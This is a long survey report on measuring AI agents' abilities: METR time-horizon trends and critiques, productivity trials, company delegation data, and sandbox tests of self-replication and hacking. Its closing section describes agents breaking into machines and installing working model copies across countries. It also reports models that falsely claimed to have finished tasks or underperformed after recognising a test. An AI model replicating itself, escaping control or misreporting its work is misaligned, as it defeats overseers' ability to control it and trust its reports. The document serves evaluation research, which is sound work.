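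The two figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to about 46 in seven months, a little over a 40-hour week. But the interval around the 12 hours is wide, so many other rates would also fit.

### A projection from GPT-4

If a horizon starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup> after *m* months. GPT-4's published horizon on the original test was about five minutes, and Opus 4.5 came out 32 months after GPT-4. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 × 2<sup>32/7</sup>, or about 119 minutes, if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 5 × 2<sup>32/4.3</sup>, or about 870 minutes (14.5 hours), if it doubles every 4.3 months.

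The measured task length for Opus 4.5 was about five hours. Projections using a seven-month doubling time underestimated this by a factor of about two and a half, and those using a 4.3-month doubling time overestimated it by a factor of nearly three. A doubling time of about five and a half months would have been right.

Part of the second error comes from mixing two tests. The 4.3-month doubling time comes from Time Horizon 1.1, where GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes. Starting from there gives about 10 hours for Opus 4.5, still nearly twice the 5 hours 20 minutes it scored on the same test. The rest of the error comes from starting with GPT-4. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the March version, so horizons had hardly grown in eight months and most of the growth came later. Applying the same doubling time to o3's two hours in April 2025 gives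 about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.5, well within the interval.

Someone drawing this line in 2023 would not have known either rate, because METR had not yet measured them. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a month. They expected agents to be able to finish such tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or sooner if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

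Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail more often at longer tasks because every minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The horizon would be a half-life, as for a radioactive atom, and the chance of success would be 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the horizon. This is LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, applied to minutes of work instead of words.

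Under this model, the horizon at one success rate determines the horizon at every other. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, an agent would take nearly four years to go from 50% to 99% reliability on a given task, or a little over two years if they double every 4.3 months.

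For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% one, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the third that a constant rate predicts. The constant rate fitted GPT-5 less well. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's original figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% one, where the constant rate predicts 44 minutes for the latter. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the constant rate also predicts a 6% chance of finishing a four-hour task, while the logistic curve in the worked example gives 20%. The constant rate overestimates success on short tasks and, if METR's curve is right, underestimates it on long ones.

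Ord noticed that the human results departed further from a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would put their success rate below 1% on twelve-hour tasks (Ord printed 6.25%, which is the value for six hours). Their actual success rate was still above 20%. They may have been better at noticing and repairing mistakes, but the group also mixed strong and weak workers, and the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

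In a 2026 analysis, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on, and to fall more for people than for agents. Ord then changed his position, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. If the rate does fall, agents would do better on tasks beyond their horizon than the half-life model predicts.

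That conclusion may not follow either. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that METR's curve alone cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and the agent fails at a constant rate on each kind, low for the easy ones and high for the hard ones. The agent tends to fail early on hard tasks, so most of its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The average failure rate therefore falls with length, even though the rate is constant within every task. A logistic curve like METR's is compatible even with a failure rate that rises as the agent works, when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

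Repeated runs can show whether an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of a given length has an even chance on each task or reliably solves only some of them. If every task has an even chance, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in METR's data, all the runs of an agent on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, when independent runs would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Agents therefore tend to succeed consistently on some tasks of a given length and fail consistently on others.

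Zhao measured how much shorter tasks must be for two runs to both succeed as often as one run does on the longer tasks. If the average failure rate is constant or falling, the shorter tasks must be at most half as long. For the five leading models in METR's original data, they could be more than half as long, which suggests a rising rate. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also relies on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and Zhao acknowledges that human time may only be a rough measure of difficulty.

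Ord interpreted the constant rate as a sign that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes, but the horizon data can't show whether he was right. Experiments that lengthen the same task and score every step, such as the one Sinha and colleagues ran with running totals, provide better evidence.

### Equal steps on the chart

On METR's chart, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks as impressive as raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found that the first increase was much easier to achieve.

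Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared difficulty with human time. Where METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles, they fitted a flexible curve called a spline. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the 2-minute tasks can do many of the 30-minute ones too. To check that they had not just fitted noise, they held out some families of tasks and predicted the results on them. The spline did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy.

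GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat region, where a small difference in ability changes the estimate a lot, so it is a particularly poor starting point for a projection. This sensitivity may also help explain why the estimate for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR changed the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend in their reanalysis. They also plotted each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR had apparently been tracking ability quite well, even where its minutes were misleading. But they saw no guarantee that difficulty would keep rising steadily beyond the tasks now available. Between a week and a month, it could level off again or rise much more steeply.

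### Uncertain human times

A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human times used to calculate it, and many of those are rough. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. For the other tasks, the mean human time usually came from about four attempts, some of which had failed.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included, which made the intervals 14% wider. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. If METR's workers as a group were faster or slower than average by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, every horizon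 would change by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all these variations, because doubling every human time would double every horizon, which would raise the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the date at which agents reach a given length by only 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the seven-month rate.

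An error that grows with task length is more serious. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than an average professional. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the measured horizons of recent models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. The 26 long tasks with estimated times raise the same problem, since nobody knows whether experts misjudge a three-day task by the same factor as a three-hour one.

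### Clean tasks and judgement

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, a program can check the answer, and the agent seldom has to deal with other people, scarce resources or a situation that changes while it works. Training with automatic rewards suits such tasks especially well, so agents could improve at them much faster than at other work.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the surroundings could change. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their scores on messy and tidy tasks rose at a similar pace. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers agents' scores more than it slows their improvement. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, and the team could not rule out slower progress on real jobs. They also applied their method to SWE-bench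 Verified, where the length of tasks agents could finish doubled even faster, about every 70 days. They attributed some of that speed to engineers underestimating how long the easiest repairs would take a newcomer.

The method also works less well outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though with very different time horizons. But on tasks about understanding videos, the time a person needed hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study with a similar result for a broad range of economically useful work. A time horizon has little meaning if long tasks are no harder for an agent than short ones.

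METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. METR chose tasks that would matter for automating AI research, where somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

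METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A model could evidently reach that bar without producing a test that METR's own staff would want to use. The scores also cover only two kinds of task, which is a small sample of human judgement, and they depend on the opinions of the people who gave them.

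Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread slowly, welcomed the open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did badly at them. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) uses company data to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

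Establishing a trend requires the same measurement at several dates, but for judgement METR has little more than the assessments "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to check.

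## Trials and records of agents in real work

Since 2025, several groups have measured what AI adds to paid work. Unlike a benchmark task, which ends with a verdict from a program or a grader, paid work ends when a colleague accepts the change, a client accepts the design or a customer installs the new version. The people doing it also usually know things about the job that nobody has written down. METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned when programmers could use AI. Other researchers and the AI companies counted what people produced once agents were in daily use.

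### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects they already helped to run. On average, the programmers had spent five years on their project and contributed 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict reviewers.

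Each programmer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each issue. In one issue, a function that splits text into sentences found an extra sentence for every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The programmer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. After the coin flip, the programmer had to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

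Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. In one, programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 56% faster, but the model's training data may have included many such servers. Studies inside companies had found 14 to 51% more output, measured in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise all of these without more work getting done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split a job into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having programmers define each issue before the coin flip, then measuring how long the issue took, including any corrections after review.

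When programmers were allowed to use AI, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | 38% shorter |
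| The programmers, before the work | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, after the work | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

An issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, and the programmers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. They misjudged AI's effect even though their predictions of how long an issue would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). This makes surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them weak evidence, even when those people are experts who have just done the work.

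The raw gap was 34%. The researchers adjusted it to 19% because random assignment had left AI with slightly harder issues, judging by the programmers' own predictions.

### Why AI slowed them down

The researchers labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings by activity. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing the results. They were also idle slightly more often. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

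Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge of the code. Programmers were slowed more on the issues they knew best. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it. The trial had 16 participants, too few to establish how much each cause mattered.

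The result need not conflict with METR's own time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take newcomers. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of completing tasks that take them about an hour. The issues in the trial took maintainers two hours on average. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as Kwa and colleagues found, they would need 10 to 36 hours, far beyond the model's horizon. The model would therefore seldom have resolved these issues without the programmers' supervision.

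A programmer starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code has less of an advantage over the AI. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with AI saving such programmers a lot of time, and that more reliable models might well speed up even the experts they had studied.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that recent models did speed developers up. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to risk working without AI. Others took part but did not submit the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

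If AI halves the time for half of a developer's work and doesn't affect the rest, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer withholds from the trial every job that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who needs two hours for each of three issues would take six hours to finish them one at a time. With three agents running at once, the same developer might finish all three in three hours. If the developer logs three hours for each issue, each appears to have taken 50% longer, even though the total time was halved.

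The direction of the change since early 2025 is fairly well established, but its size is not, and METR has been looking for other ways to measure it. In one attempt, listed in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff to find an upper limit on the time saved.

### Passing the tests and passing review

METR (2025) prepared 18 real issues from two large projects. Each had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the original programmer had also written tests for it. Becker and colleagues reported early evidence from work of this kind that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone could often write the core of a solution correctly, but typically left out documentation, broke the project's style rules or omitted important tests.

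In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the automatic tests. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce acceptable work on only about 40% of the tasks. Fable 5.2 scored a similar 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, though that benchmark uses different tasks.

Code rejected at this stage can still be useful. Reviewers also send back people's first versions, and the programmers in METR's trial made the changes their reviewers requested before their work was merged. METR presented its finding as a warning about agents that receive no human feedback. A few comments might make many of the rejected solutions acceptable, but someone would have to read the code and write them.

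### More code than finished software

By 2026, reviewing had become a large burden. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

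*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. That is mildly reassuring about quality, although teams tolerate many bugs that are not serious enough to make them undo a change. The doubling is harder to interpret, because the easiest way to meet a demand for twice as many pull requests is to make each one smaller.

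Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at what reached users. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra work may have gone into bigger or better releases, but some must have stalled at stages that agents speed up less, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Downloads matter because code has value only if somebody wants it, though they are a harsh measure, since people don't install more programs just because more exist.

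Epoch AI also found a large increase in output among OpenAI's engineers. It examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and had language models estimate how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. But Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

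Thomas Kwa of METR made a similar adjustment to figures from Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as what a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

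The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. People compare the finished product with a professional's, so the gain cannot come only from agents getting better at satisfying automatic tests. METR's finding that models lag on judgement does not mean that they improve only where a program can check the answer.

Freelance work suits agents in one respect, because the client writes the brief for an outsider who is not expected to know the company's history or its code. This makes a freelance project more like METR's benchmark tasks than like an employee's ordinary day. Even so, a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would receive work below the professional standard on about three in five of them, and would have to work out which ones.

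### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents inside a company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimated how often the company's agents completed, without human intervention, the tasks that researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the results for two lengths of task.

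| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when asked to watch a training run for problems, but only 25% of the time when asked to write code for running models and serving them to users.

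OpenAI cautioned that the mix of tasks had changed. The rise could come from better models, researchers learning which tasks to delegate, or both. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because researchers can still pick the easier three-hour tasks.

In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the daily peak. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day, and usage at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. These figures don't measure how much the agents accomplished, because a stuck agent also adds running time and cost.

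In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and METR's trial is a good reason not to take such answers at face value. In interviews, researchers were more critical, complaining about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, Codex had helped produce key insights about training.

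eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* covered an earlier set of OpenAI's figures, in which more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Many agents that need help are still useful, so someone who wants to get work done can count all the successes, but only the unaided ones show whether agents can do research without people.

Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report from October. The company was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

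### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam compared the data from OpenAI and Google with the long time horizons that people derive from METR's chart. METR could not measure the newest models precisely, so Naam used time horizons on METR's tasks estimated from each model's score on the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Naam also used *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts very rapid progress. All the comparisons are at 80% success.

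| Horizon from benchmarks or forecasts | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives company horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared each company's data with an estimate for the same model instead of the leading models, the gap was about four times smaller, with factors of 33 and 41. Those figures are fairer for judging whether benchmarks exaggerate what a given model can do at work.

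Naam also argued that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

OpenAI's two published success rates allow a rough check. If METR's S-shaped curve applies, and the typical task in each group lies at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve through the two points gives these horizons:

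| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, but it is rough because it extrapolates the curve far below the two-hour tasks where the curve starts. The 50% horizon requires much less extrapolation. By contrast, it grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is about the pace of METR's chart.

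Naam's claim that progress is slow depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish a long job, but the length of job they could finish 80% of the time hardly changed. A manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% figure, and by that measure Naam's pessimism seems justified.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam's critics replied that the ECI might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks in the company data were impossible. Others might add that the tasks people give agents are not a typical selection.

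The largest potential correction concerns whose time is counted. METR counts the time newcomers to the code would take. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, the two companies' figures of 12 and 9 minutes are too. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, the 12 minutes would become one to three and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. The ratio may be quite different at OpenAI, but it is large enough that the 33-fold gap can't be taken as a plain measure of how far benchmarks overstate ability.

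Tasks at work are also messier than METR's, which affects what counts as success. If a researcher forgets to mention something and the agent has to ask about it, the agent has not finished the task unaided.

Impossible tasks shorten an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. A task may be impossible because it depends on a file the agent has no permission to open, or on an idea that turns out not to work. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, and that on the others each doubling of length halves the agent's odds of success. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). It can do that only on tasks one sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon for possible tasks. If every task were possible, its 80% horizon would be one quarter of that 50% horizon. The impossible tasks therefore cut the 80% horizon by three quarters, but the 50% horizon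 by only about 30%.

If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. This could explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon barely moved while its 50% horizon more than doubled. Success rates on very short tasks would help test this explanation. If agents still fail at 15% of tasks that take a person one minute, the problem is probably the tasks or how people assign them. If they almost never fail at such tasks, the low 80% horizon is a real weakness of the agents.

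People's choices about what to delegate could make agents look better or worse than they are. Agents look better if researchers keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail at, but worse on short tasks if researchers do the quick, easy ones themselves because explaining them would take longer. People also delegate more ambitious tasks as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and outside academics, found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If people also delegate harder tasks of any given length, the success rate will rise more slowly than agents' ability.

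Correcting for units and impossible tasks could therefore remove most or even all of the 33-fold gap, but only on assumptions that outsiders cannot yet verify. Naam's practical point holds even if units explain the whole gap. A company whose employees know its code has to compare agents with those employees, and an agent with a benchmark horizon of many hours may be dependable only on work that would take them a few minutes.

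The suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead is harder to assess. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, so the figures don't show which company is ahead. Naam used little or no Anthropic data for this reason, and called on the company to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

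## Laboratory tests of replication, hacking and AI research by agents

The gravest claims of 2023 were about an agent that keeps itself running and makes copies of itself. Employers don't ask agents to do this, so workplace records wouldn't show it. Researchers instead test replication in sandboxes, closed computer systems where an agent can't harm anyone outside. They also test hacking there, because an agent without money could take over other people's computers. Agents that improve AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, and researchers have had to look inside AI companies to measure how agents affect AI research.

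### Twelve tasks in 2023

The outside testers mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* worked for ARC Evals, which later became METR. Their own study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), defined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a combination of four abilities. The system can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines and improve them, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

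The definition does not require an agent to escape from its developer, because someone else might steal or leak the weights, as people had done with Meta's LLaMA. The researchers argued that once a system has all four abilities, it is much harder to put an upper limit on the damage it could do, because any estimate would have to allow for thousands or millions of copies running for years.

Researchers built four agents, three on GPT-4 (one used a pre-release version) and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted the same twelve tasks once each.

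| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 of 4 |
| Eight harder tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server, and obtaining a student's login by a deceptive email | 0 of 4 |

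The agents completed 9 of 48 runs. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but failed when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student. The student had consented to the test, and the researchers intercepted all messages. When Claude was asked to make sure that its scaffold would always restart after a crash, it issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if the scaffold had been running on that machine.

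The models sometimes refused, including ten times in one run of the email task. The researchers overrode these refusals because they wanted to measure the agents' abilities rather than their inclinations.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so the exact total means little. The failures are more informative, because the researchers chose tasks easier than ARA, and an agent that could survive and spread in the real world should have passed most of them. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were "far from capable of ARA", and that casual users of the same models were very unlikely to come close.

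The researchers would not say the same of the next generation, such as models trained with 100 times as much effective computing power. Better scaffolds, further training or larger models might each make a large difference, and they knew of no evidence that performance on such tasks improves smoothly enough to predict. They recommended testing models during training as well as afterwards.

### RepliBench and its separate steps

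The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced AI, built a larger test called *RepliBench*. It has 20 evaluations containing 65 tasks, and divides replication into four parts.

| Part | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights | Copy weights out of a system with security measures |
| Obtaining money and computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
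| Installing copies on new machines | Set up a copy that can then make another copy |
| Keeping access to the machines | Build software to coordinate a network of machines |

AISI used simulated payment services and cloud providers where it could. In 2025 it tested seven leading models. The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. That number fell to 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions.

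One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>). One success in ten may be enough for an agent that can retry without consequences, but an agent that raises an alarm on its first failure needs a much higher success rate.

Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing a machine on a cloud provider's website or sending cryptocurrency. All of them failed an identity check that required a photograph and a matching identity card. They also struggled to get past realistic protection of the model weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

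Some low scores may be due to models avoiding the tasks. AISI saw models do nothing and then report that they had finished, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refuse to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

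The 60% is a success rate on separate, simplified tasks. If replication took four independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It would also have to remain undetected throughout, and AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Kinniment and colleagues had been unable to rule out that the next generation of models would have this ability, but two years later models still lacked it, although they could do many of its parts.

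### Complete copies in 2026

In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested the whole sequence. A run succeeded only if the agent broke into a second machine, installed a language model and its scaffold there, and got the new copy to answer requests.

| Model | Released | Success when the agent did not refuse | Success in all runs |
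|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

Most of these percentages come from about 35 to 50 runs, but a rise from 6 successes in 37 to 29 in 36 within three months is much too large to be chance. Installing the copy was the difficult part. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run it did not refuse, but only about one run in six ended with a working copy. AISI had found the same weakness.

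The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers. They installed a Qwen model instead, so their scores measure how well they can copy another model. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models for anyone to download, and Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

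In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This single successful chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help. In repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each target had a different weakness.

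A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, one successor takes about 17 attempts, while at 81% it takes one or two. The rise in success rates therefore makes it much easier for a population to grow, if there are enough suitable machines to attack.

Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle outside the laboratory was probably finding reachable, poorly protected servers with large enough graphics chips. There are few such servers at present. In the tests, the researchers told their agents which machine to attack and gave that machine a single weakness that was easy to exploit.

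Smaller models would weaken this obstacle. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. In October they reported that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach that level by the end of 2026.

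Such a population might take days to double, which is slow for malicious software, but no one could switch it off from a central point. The most capable models still seldom run on consumer hardware, as Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023, but replication may not require such a capable model.

As the scores rose, two leading companies gave them less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category that no longer affects releases, and Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards.

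### The length of hacking tasks

AISI also uses METR's method to measure how long a hacking task an agent can complete. The tasks test skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in a website or a compiled program. Experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

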